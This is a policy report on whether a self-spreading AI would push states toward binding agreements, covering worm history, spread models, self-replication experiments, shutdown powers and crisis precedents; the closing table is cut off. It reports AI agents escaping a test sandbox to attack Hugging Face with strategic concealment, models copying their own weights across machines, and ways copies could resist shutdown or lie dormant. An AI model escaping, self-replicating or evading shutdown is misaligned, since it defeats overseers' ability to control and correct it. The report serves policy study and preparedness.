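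The Council of Europe set up a committee to draft the Convention on Cybercrime in 1997 and published a draft about a week before the ILOVEYOU worm appeared, so the worm did not trigger the convention. It gave the negotiators a vivid example and may have won them some support, but there is little sign that it changed the text or sped up the negotiations. The Philippines, where the worm originated, did not join the convention until 2018.

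Conficker is a better precedent for cooperation between rivals. Infected machines looked for orders every day at a list of internet addresses that the worm generated, so defenders could cut off its author by registering or blocking those addresses first. When Microsoft announced a joint effort to do this in February 2009, it named China's domain registry as a partner. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across about 110 national and other registries, and the defenders persuaded registries around the world to block them. Governments took little direct part in the effort, and the defenders' working group concluded in its own review that it had kept the author from using the infected machines but had failed to clean them up.

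After the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017, governments mostly argued about who was responsible. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. WannaCry relied on an attack tool that the American NSA had developed and unknown people had leaked. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, halted most of its spread on the first day by registering a web address that the worm checked, though he did not know this would stop it.

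NotPetya struck Ukraine first, but it also reached the Danish shipping company Maersk and spread back into Russia, where the oil company Rosneft reported an attack. A weapon that harms its maker's own country should be good evidence of a shared threat. But a UN expert group on how states should behave in cyberspace, with American, Russian and Chinese members, had already failed to agree in June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry and days before NotPetya. Later UN groups reached agreement in 2021, but on voluntary norms.

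None of these worms led to a treaty that limits what software governments may build. The Budapest Convention and the UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, require states to punish people who make or spread malicious programs for criminal purposes. Export controls come closer to restricting the software itself. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting states, added tools for delivering "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers complained that the rule would hinder their work, and members narrowed it in 2017.

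One reason there is no treaty on worms is that governments find them useful. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It also spread to computers far from its target. A government that has used such a weapon, or expects to need one, has reason to prefer rules that apply only to criminals.

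### How quickly a worm spreads

A simple model shows why governments could do nothing while Slammer was spreading. Let a be the share of vulnerable computers that a worm has infected. Then

da/dt = K·a(1 − a)

where K is the number of machines that one infected machine can infect per unit of time while nearly all the others are still clean. The factor a is there because every infected machine looks for new victims. The factor 1 − a slows the growth as more and more attempts hit machines that already have the worm. If T is the moment when half the machines are infected, the solution is

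a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

The number of infected machines follows an S-shaped curve over time. At first the number doubles every 0.69/K units of time, and near the end the curve flattens because few targets remain.

Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003, and the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, each infected machine was infecting about five others a minute, and the worm would go from one machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or 138 seconds. If the calculation includes the factor 1 − a, the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected, the worm reaches only half the machines after 138 seconds and 90 per cent after about 165.

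About three minutes after its release, the Slammer worm was making 55 million attempts a second to find new victims, and parts of the internet could not carry the traffic. It still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* states that it spread too quickly for people to respond effectively. Governments would have had hardly any time to contact one another before most of the vulnerable machines were infected.

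Slammer was nevertheless easy to remove. Administrators could restart the server and then patch it or close the port the worm used, an expert told IT World Canada, and Microsoft had released the patch the previous summer. The worm carried no instructions to do damage, although Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased victims' hard drives. Slammer got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, but the reactor was shut down at the time.

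In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) warned that a well-designed worm could take over 10 million computers, and called for an equivalent of the US Centers for Disease Control to deal with worms. They presented this as a matter of national cybersecurity, and the response team that the US government opened in September 2003 was also a national body.

If defenders clean a share m of the infected machines per unit of time, early growth in the model depends on K − m, so the worm spreads only if it infects machines faster than people clean them. Nobody could have cleaned machines as fast as Slammer infected them. Defenders have a much better chance against a program that takes hours or days to make each copy.

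### Why a large AI would spread more slowly

Slammer was 376 bytes long. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights of a powerful AI model fill one terabyte, which is nearly three billion times as much. Sending one copy over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take about 2.2 hours. If the number of copies doubled every 2.2 hours, going from one to 75,000 would take about 36 hours instead of 138 seconds.

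Over a faster link, at 10 gigabits per second, each copy would take 13 minutes. Finding somewhere to run the copy is probably the greater obstacle. Slammer could use any unpatched database server of the right type, but a one-terabyte model needs about a terabyte of fast memory to run at a useful speed, roughly what a server with eight high-end AI chips has. Running 75,000 copies would take about 600,000 chips, and the owners would probably notice that someone else was using them. The number of suitable machines that the AI could break into would therefore limit its spread, and that number may be far smaller than the number of vulnerable computers.

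The estimate leaves out the time an AI would need to find each machine, break in and start the copy. It also assumes that the AI must transfer its entire model. A smaller model would need fewer resources, and an agent might be able to download a public model at its destination instead.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on the separate skills that self-replication requires, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. AISI considers a model unlikely to self-replicate if it lacks any of these skills, but does not claim that a model with all of them could combine them to do so.

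AISI published its results to date in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

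The research group Palisade then tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed agents to break into a computer with a deliberately planted flaw, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent.

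The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed a version of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Qwen models could copy their own weights, and the best of them succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. In one demonstration, a Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and reached others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

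Success was less common further down the chain. A larger Qwen model produced a working copy in 19 per cent of runs against the first target, 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third. A population of copies can sustain itself only if each copy leaves at least one successor on average. At 6 per cent, a copy would need to reach about 17 suitable targets before anyone removed it.

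The researchers supplied the targets in the experiment, and the agents knew each one's address. Each target had a single simple flaw, login details that the agent could extract, enough AI chips to run the model and no additional defences. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. A security expert named O'Reilly said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet released a worm that carried its own language model. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents getting out of control on their own. The Decoder points out that the study tested whether models can replicate when told to, not whether they would do so without being told.

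Guan and colleagues built a worm around a small language model and worked around part of the hardware problem by having infected machines without a suitable chip send queries to infected machines that had one. They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Windows computers and household-type devices. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

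The worm spread much more slowly than Slammer. The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, whereas the simple model of spread would predict repeated doubling. The network was easier to infect than a real one, because every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers had also written special tools to help the AI model install its copies. In most of the experiments, the copies used a shared pool of chips. In a separate test of whether the worm could set up its model on a captured chip, it succeeded in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

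In October 2026 two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. In one experiment, a small model got an AI system running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, they split a model across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. They expect such a system to double only every few days, but they think defenders would struggle to stop it, as there would be no single off switch.

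In a third experiment, GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the July attack, spread to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes how the test differed from reality. The machines imitated Android devices and had an open connection that required no login. They were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directed the copying from a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, said the experiments did not show self-replication and that Anthropic had set them up to succeed.

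Kurtzer is right that no system in this test carried its own controlling intelligence from device to device. The three experiments show separate parts of what a replicator would need. Anthropic's forecast that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 assumes that they keep improving at their past rate, and even then they would only match its performance in a simplified test. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* makes the stronger claim that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by then.

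Together, these tests make a self-spreading AI much more plausible than it was in early 2025, at least on poorly defended networks. But in the two studies that produced a full chain of copies, a person told the system to spread, so neither was a loss-of-control episode.

### Would states respond differently to a self-spreading AI?

The record of worms counts against the fifth premise. Software companies, registries and administrators usually stopped them, and a government could protect its own machines without a promise from a rival by installing the same patch as everyone else. A patched server in Germany was safe from Slammer even if thousands of servers in South Korea were not.

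An AI that can change its methods would weaken some of the protection that patching provides. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they exploit has been enough to interrupt them. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out a new attack for each machine, and it could read about flaws published after its model's training ended. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against machines with such flaws. If one patch can't end the danger, copies that survive in one country still threaten all the others, which gives officials more reason to care whether rival countries remove the worm from their machines.

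How far this goes is uncertain. Guan and colleagues suggest using the same kind of agent to find and repair flaws before an attacker does, which might restore some of the defenders' advantage. States have also tolerated persistent infections. Conficker was still on millions of machines years after the working group formed, and no government treated this as a reason for a treaty, partly because the worm did little once its author had lost contact with it. A surviving AI's persistence would not matter much politically unless it kept causing trouble or at least looked likely to.

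If only large data centres can run a dangerous model, the countries that host them could deal with most of the problem, and slower spread would give them time to act together. This makes an agreement easier to reach but also less necessary, since the United States could deal with much of the problem at home. Small models that run on household devices would still require many countries to cooperate, but they would be slower and, for now, much less capable.

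A self-spreading AI could easily lead to sanctions before negotiations if officials suspected an attack. The models that copied themselves most successfully in these tests came from Chinese companies, and anyone can download them. Investigators who found Qwen's weights on an infected server would know who had trained the model, but not who had released it or whether anyone had meant it to spread. Governments took months to publicly blame North Korea and Russia for the worms of 2017.

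Criminal law would help less with a self-spreading AI than it did with worms. The offences in the Budapest Convention require intent, so a developer whose agent escaped and spread by accident would probably not have committed one. Morris, by contrast, meant to enter other people's computers. A government hit by an accidental release could identify the source but have no law that fits, as happened to Philippine prosecutors in 2000. States could close that gap without giving up any weapons by signing a narrow agreement, for example one that required them to report a spreading system and help trace its copies.

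## What it would take to stop a spreading AI, and who would have to agree

Tracing an AI's copies is useful only if somebody can then switch them off, and who can do that depends on where the copies are running. A government can stop an AI on its developer's own servers at home without foreign help, but it may need help from dozens of other governments if the AI has spread to hijacked machines around the world. The fifth premise, that officials conclude they need one another to stop the next episode, is therefore stronger when the AI has spread abroad.

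### Four places an AI might be running

The table takes the United States as the home country, because most of the known episodes of 2026 began there.

| Where the AI runs | Who can cut it off | Legal basis | Does it take foreign consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer's servers | The developer | Ownership of the machines | No, if they are at home |
| A domestic cloud | The cloud company | Its contract with the customer, or a court order | No |
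| A foreign cloud | The company that runs the data centre, or the host government | The host country's law | Usually |
| Many hijacked machines | Owners, network operators and police in each country | Warrants at home, local law elsewhere | Yes, from each country with copies |

The July attack on Hugging Face came from computers that OpenAI could turn off, yet the company took nine days to find and stop the last version of its research model. A government trying to force a reluctant developer to act might have taken longer. The Future Society points out that California, New York and the EU require developers to report incidents, but "reporting is not response", and no US federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The EU has somewhat more power because its AI Act lets the European Commission make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

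Cloud companies rent out computers by the hour, and an agent could get access to one with stolen login details or a new account. The company can suspend the account under its terms of service, but it first has to notice the agent, which looks much like any other customer's AI. Cutting power to the whole data center avoids the search for the right account, but it also stops the work of every other customer, which may include a hospital.

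Shutting down an AI in a data centre abroad may require the host state's consent. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. If an American company runs the data centre, American officials could still act quickly through the company, whose engineers can often switch machines off remotely. Local law may, however, make the company liable to the customers it cuts off. Otherwise, the officials have to ask the host state for help. A White House review group reported in 2013 that formal foreign requests to the United States for records took about 10 months on average. In the Palisade experiment, by comparison, a model reached machines in three more countries in under three hours. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to keep a contact point open around the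 clock, which is much faster, but these contact points deal with evidence, and neither China nor Russia has joined the convention.

Hijacked machines are the hardest case because they have so many owners. One version of PlugX, a spying program that American prosecutors attribute to hackers working for China, spread by USB stick and kept infecting machines after its operators had abandoned it. The French security company Sekoia took over an internet address that the program contacted, and found that the program would delete itself on command. French police used that command in France. The FBI used it on about 4,200 computers in the United States, relying on a power American judges have had since 2016 to issue a single warrant for remote access to infected computers in many parts of the country. Sekoia offered other governments the same method and left each to decide whether its own law allowed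 it.

The PlugX clean-up needed no new treaty and no help from China. But the malware had a built-in command for removing it and no defences against removal. An AI that could change its methods would probably be harder to remove, and copies would survive wherever local authorities lacked the legal power or the will to act.

### The American shutdown bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to give the US government a clear power over developers. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill's text carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The attack may have affected the bill's timing and publicity, but it can hardly have given the sponsors the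 idea.

The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. If the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to obey while it appealed, preserve the model's weights and records, and accept a compliance check, which might include an inspection of its premises. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

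The bill sets a lower threshold for this power than its sponsors' announcement suggests. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the bill, an incident counts if a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, or if the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. A model that obtained its own weights without permission could therefore qualify before it had harmed anyone.

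The bill might not have covered the July break-in, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists this as an open question. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so that term could still cover the escape.

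The bill also applies only to companies that offer a system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, but never released the research model that carried out most of it. The bill might therefore have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model.

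Semafor raised the technical objection that a capable model may resist a shutdown by disabling the switch, hiding its motives or copying itself across the internet. Copying matters most here, because the bill requires a company to be able to turn off its own system but not copies on other people's machines. A developer that has published its model's weights, as several Chinese companies have, also couldn't turn off the copies that others have downloaded. The department could investigate outside the United States only as far as existing law allowed, and the bill contains no procedure for handling a shutdown request from a foreign government.

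On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. The FRONTIER Act, another bill with sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Both bills would control American companies under American law. If either passed, officials might feel less need for an agreement with other countries, since they could stop an episode that began and stayed in the United States.

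### RAND's three last resorts

A government that could not find every copy of an AI might consider measures that affect the whole world. Vermeer examined three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. They would make sense only against an AI far more dangerous than any that escaped in 2026.

The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon that explodes in space induces high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics attached to them. An American test above the Pacific in 1962 damaged street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions.

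For this to work, the pulse would have to disable enough of the AI's hardware, and nobody can know whether it would without trying it. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a metal-clad one without windows reduces it to a tenth. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it, who need electricity too. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. So while this is the only option the United States could carry out without foreign cooperation, it would depend heavily on foreign governments believing the American explanation. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all three conditions would hold. A 1963 treaty already bans nuclear explosions in space, though the United States has maintained that it does not cover the use of weapons in war.

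Shutting down the internet would be less violent but would require control over many more organisations. Vermeer considered three parts of the system:

- **The name system**, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would probably fail about a day after the root servers stopped, but an AI could keep using numerical addresses.
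- **The routing system**, which directs traffic between networks. Stopping it would require nearly all of the large backbone providers to act together, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- **The physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

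Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

One country can disconnect itself more easily, as Egypt did for five days in 2011 by ordering its internet providers to stop service. A 1934 American law allows the president to close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, though lawyers dispute whether it covers the internet. Disconnecting would protect a country that the AI had not yet reached, but it would do nothing about copies already inside the country.

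Vermeer's third option is to release AI programs against the rogue AI. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and another would search for its copies and delete them. The second kind would have to be skilled enough to break into the machines the rogue AI controls, strong enough to defeat it and still under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because a program that waits for human permission could lose to one that doesn't. The main advantage of such a program is that its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could.

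In 2003, somebody released Welchia, a simple worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch, but its traffic disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. An AI sent to hunt down a spreading AI would have the same legal problem, since it would be breaking into computers in other countries without permission. A government that found the hunting AI in its military network might not care that it was looking for something else.

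Vermeer considers hunting programs more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that coordination before a crisis could open up better options. The study supports the first conclusion more directly than the second, because Vermeer chose measures that one country could take alone and left out cutting power to particular data centres. He therefore did not test whether states acting together would do better. He argues that if no single measure can work everywhere, stopping the AI will require many smaller local measures, which depend on the cooperation of people in each place.

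### Plans for an emergency

Most proposals for dealing with a loss of control begin with deciding to treat it as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and that developers' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. They warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommended escalation procedures that developers practise regularly, better tracking of computing power and containment measures that staff can use quickly.

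Several later proposals were meant to supply the missing thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a warning scale on which level 5 means control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work. The July break-in is hard to place on this scale. Strategic concealment and measurable harm are signs of level 4, but the scale mostly counts incidents in products already in use, and this one happened in a test.

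*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Some events would be escalated immediately, regardless of harm, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox to the organization. California's SB 53, by contrast, treats the theft of weights as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

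Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten cases and rated the only loss-of-control case, which involved an autonomous agent, as an "alert". In this middle category, governments should share information or offer help without coordinating a response. Even criteria designed to catch danger early may not lead governments to act together over a small episode.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI resists control. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. Resistance calls for increasingly severe steps that officials have authorised beforehand, from isolating particular machines to shutting down national networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. In either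 case, people should remove the AI before they restore service, because an AI that resists may leave dormant copies that restart once the restrictions end.

The middle of Gruetzemacher's three levels of response already includes international coordination. He writes that dealing with an AI established in several countries will require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. Like Vermeer, he is concerned with catastrophes, and his definition would exclude every known episode of 2026. Their work is not entirely independent, since Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

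Governments have done some of this preparation. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The paper infers that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the list how much planning they have done. In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used loss of control as one of three scenarios to test whether the federal government could detect and respond to AI threats. But the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed response plan, and none existed.

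European officials have begun to practise responding to an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis. British and Canadian institutes helped develop the sessions. The exercises required no treaty, but all five countries were already allies.

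### Does technical need lead to a treaty?

The argument from technical need to a binding agreement has four steps.

1. A government cannot remove an AI from machines in another country without that country's help.
2. The AI may spread faster than governments can negotiate.
3. They therefore have to agree before the crisis on what they will do.
4. They can rely on one another only if the agreement is binding.

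A rough calculation shows how much the first step matters. Suppose that the AI needs powerful chips, that its copies look for them at random throughout the world, and that some countries remove every copy as soon as it arrives. Copies then survive only in the remaining countries, and the growth rate falls to those countries' share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. If the number of copies would otherwise double every 2.2 hours, as in the earlier example of a one-terabyte model, the results are:

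| Who removes copies at once | Share of computing power | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2.2 hours |
| The United States alone | 75% | 8.8 hours |
| Every country except China | 85% | about 15 hours |
| The United States and China | 90% | 22 hours |

Real removal would be slower, so these figures are too favourable to the defenders. They still suggest that the United States could gain a good deal of time on its own, and more with China's help. But in every row the AI keeps growing somewhere. Stopping it would require action by every country where it can find enough suitable machines, including countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China.

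The second and third steps are fairly strong for an AI that doubles within hours, but weaker for the small models that Zhou and Freeman expect to double every few days, because officials could contact many people in that time. Even then, a host government would need some existing legal power to disconnect a private company's machines at a foreign request.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Registries in many countries, including China's, helped block Conficker without a treaty, and each government decided whether to accept the remedy for PlugX. Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, argues that international organisations can activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for states to agree. It suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that a UN office could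 write protocols for incidents that cross borders. These arrangements are quicker to set up than a treaty and easier to revise as the technology changes.

The voluntary efforts against worms required little of those who joined. Blocking a list of unused internet addresses takes a registry some staff time, whereas shutting down a data centre could stop a bank from operating or reveal where a government runs its military systems. A state might refuse such a request despite an informal promise, or even a binding one, since nobody could force it to comply within hours. A treaty can more reliably get governments to pass laws in advance that let officials act on a foreign request and protect companies that obey from lawsuits by their customers. This is a good reason for a binding agreement, though some governments could pass such laws without one.

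A contained episode also gives officials little direct experience of needing other countries' help. In July, Hugging Face locked the agents out and OpenAI turned them off, and neither company needed a foreign government's help or consent. An official who drew lessons only from that episode would ask for better monitoring at American companies, and would likely propose something close to the AI Kill Switch Act.

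A crisis can end safely and still show that governments need better ways to cooperate, if poor cooperation made it hard to end. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's most important messages. Nobody fired a nuclear weapon, but both governments had seen how slow their communications were, and they agreed to set up a hotline the following year.

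The July break-in exposed a smaller problem of the same kind. For a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose they were. If the two companies had been in rival countries, their governments might have spent that week suspecting each other. The episode therefore gives some support to an agreement on notification, but very little to one on shutting down foreign data centres. The best evidence for a shutdown agreement would be an episode in which an agent caused limited damage and kept running abroad for days because the host government could not or would not stop it.

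### What an agreement would have to settle

An agreement on notification would first have to define what governments must report. Limiting reports to incidents with serious harm would miss the early stage, when a warning is most useful, but if governments had to report every agent that broke a rule, officials would soon stop reading the reports. A short list of events that always require a report, such as an AI copying its weights to machines outside its developer's control, would avoid much of the argument about severity. The deadline would also have to reflect how fast an AI could spread. Fifteen days, as in the American bill, would be far too long. The World Health Organization's rules give governments 24 hours to report an event once they have assessed it. Those rules are binding, yet they did not prevent a dispute over how promptly China reported COVID-19.

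Governments would also have to report before they knew the cause, and they may be reluctant to do so if an early report looks like an admission of fault. The duty to report would probably not cover military systems. The convention that followed Chernobyl lets states choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and few governments would accept a stricter rule for AI in their armed forces.

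Shutdown requests would need a standard of evidence. A government could abuse the procedure by falsely claiming that a rogue AI was running in a rival's most valuable data centre. But if the host could demand full proof, the AI might move before the requesting state could provide it. One compromise would be to make the host comply first and let it appeal afterwards, as the American bill does with companies, and to make the requesting state pay compensation if it was wrong. The agreement would also have to specify whether the host should delete the AI or keep a copy. Investigators need the weights and logs to find out what happened, but the preserved copy is dangerous and may be valuable to the host's own developers.

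Access to foreign data centres is likely to be the hardest subject to agree on. A state that has asked for a shutdown will want to confirm that it happened, but the host will not want foreign inspectors near its companies' models or its military's computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to demand an inspection at short notice, with protections for secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but no member has ever used it. The host's own specialists could instead carry out the inspection and share their records, which would be easier politically but require more trust. Many governments would also struggle to monitor data centres in their own territory. According to The Future Society, no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

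Finally, governments would need a way to assure one another that an emergency measure was not an attack. This applies even to measures much milder than Vermeer's nuclear option. A country that suddenly cut its international connections, or sent a program into foreign networks to delete copies of an AI, could seem to be preparing for war. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of their long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead. A similar arrangement for AI emergencies would have to work with far less notice.

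A warning about a spreading AI would have to reach the right people. In December 1994 Norway notified Russia that it would soon launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the radar operators. When the rocket went up on 25 January 1995, the operators thought it might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear command case open before they established that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

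## What governments agreed after the 2026 episodes

Most of the arrangements for sending and receiving warnings about AI do not exist yet. Governments began to discuss some of them soon after the Hugging Face break-in, and by the end of September 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. The sixth premise of the trigger argument is harder to satisfy because it requires governments to turn alarm into binding law before attention fades.

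### Why timing matters

In political science, a focusing event is one that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) limits the term to sudden, fairly rare events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The event must also do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm later, and the harm must fall mainly on one place or community. The July break-in fits this description well. Although it was contained and did little damage, a focusing event needs only to reveal the possibility of something worse.

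Birkland found that these events change policy mainly when an organised group is already pressing for a proposal. In the United States, earthquakes tended to advance prevention more than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers were campaigning for earthquake safety and no comparable group was campaigning about hurricanes. A proposal may have to wait years for such an event. Congress had been arguing for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed a law 17 months later. However, that spill was a disaster, and Congress could act without another country's consent.

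John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams: the problems that people notice, the policies that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as elections and changes in public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, and somebody has to use it before it closes. Disasters open windows without warning, while other windows open on a schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal. A summit between two leaders is a scheduled window because their officials want something to announce.

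*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes what usually happens next as an "issue-attention cycle". Specialists worry about a problem before most people notice it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who feel confident that somebody can solve the problem. Their enthusiasm drops once they realise what a solution would cost and who profits from things as they are. Interest declines, and another issue replaces it. Downs added that the agencies and programmes founded when interest is highest often survive after it fades.

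A treaty is more exposed to this decline than a domestic law, because governments may sign it at the peak and then wait years for ratification. Negotiators can reduce the risk by agreeing on narrow measures that take effect immediately.

### The Hot Line of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962 without a war, although an American pilot had died when Soviet forces shot down his plane over Cuba. Less than eight months later, on 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum that set up the Hot Line.

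The short document provided for a telegraph circuit from Washington to Moscow via London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government was responsible for the equipment on its territory and for getting messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum was binding, and it took effect the day it was signed because the American president could conclude it without a Senate vote. The line opened on 30 August 1963. It carried typed messages, although it is popularly pictured as a red telephone.

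The Hot Line is the best precedent for a crisis that ended safely and still led to a binding agreement. But American negotiators had already proposed faster communication between governments in the spring of 1962, months before the Cuban missile crisis, as part of a much larger disarmament plan that was making no progress. In Kingdon's terms, the policy was ready and the crisis supplied the problem. The crisis was also a confrontation between the two governments that signed, and both leaders had waited for each other's messages while their forces prepared for war. No Chinese leader went through anything similar in July 2026, when one American company's agents broke into another's servers.

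In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a larger agreement, a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiations had begun in 1958, five years before the Hot Line was agreed, but the Cuban Missile Crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to finish.

These dates give a rough standard for judging 2026. The Hot Line memorandum came 235 days after the end of the missile crisis, and states adopted the notification convention 153 days after the Chernobyl explosion. By 4 December 2026, 136 days had passed since OpenAI admitted its role. An AI agreement reached as quickly as the Hot Line memorandum would come by 13 March 2027, so the lack of one in early December does not yet refute the sixth premise.

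### The responses, from most to least legal force

None of the responses in the table clearly created a binding obligation between states.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Who is involved | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to preserve records | Summer | US state attorneys general and OpenAI | Rests on existing law; creates no new rule |
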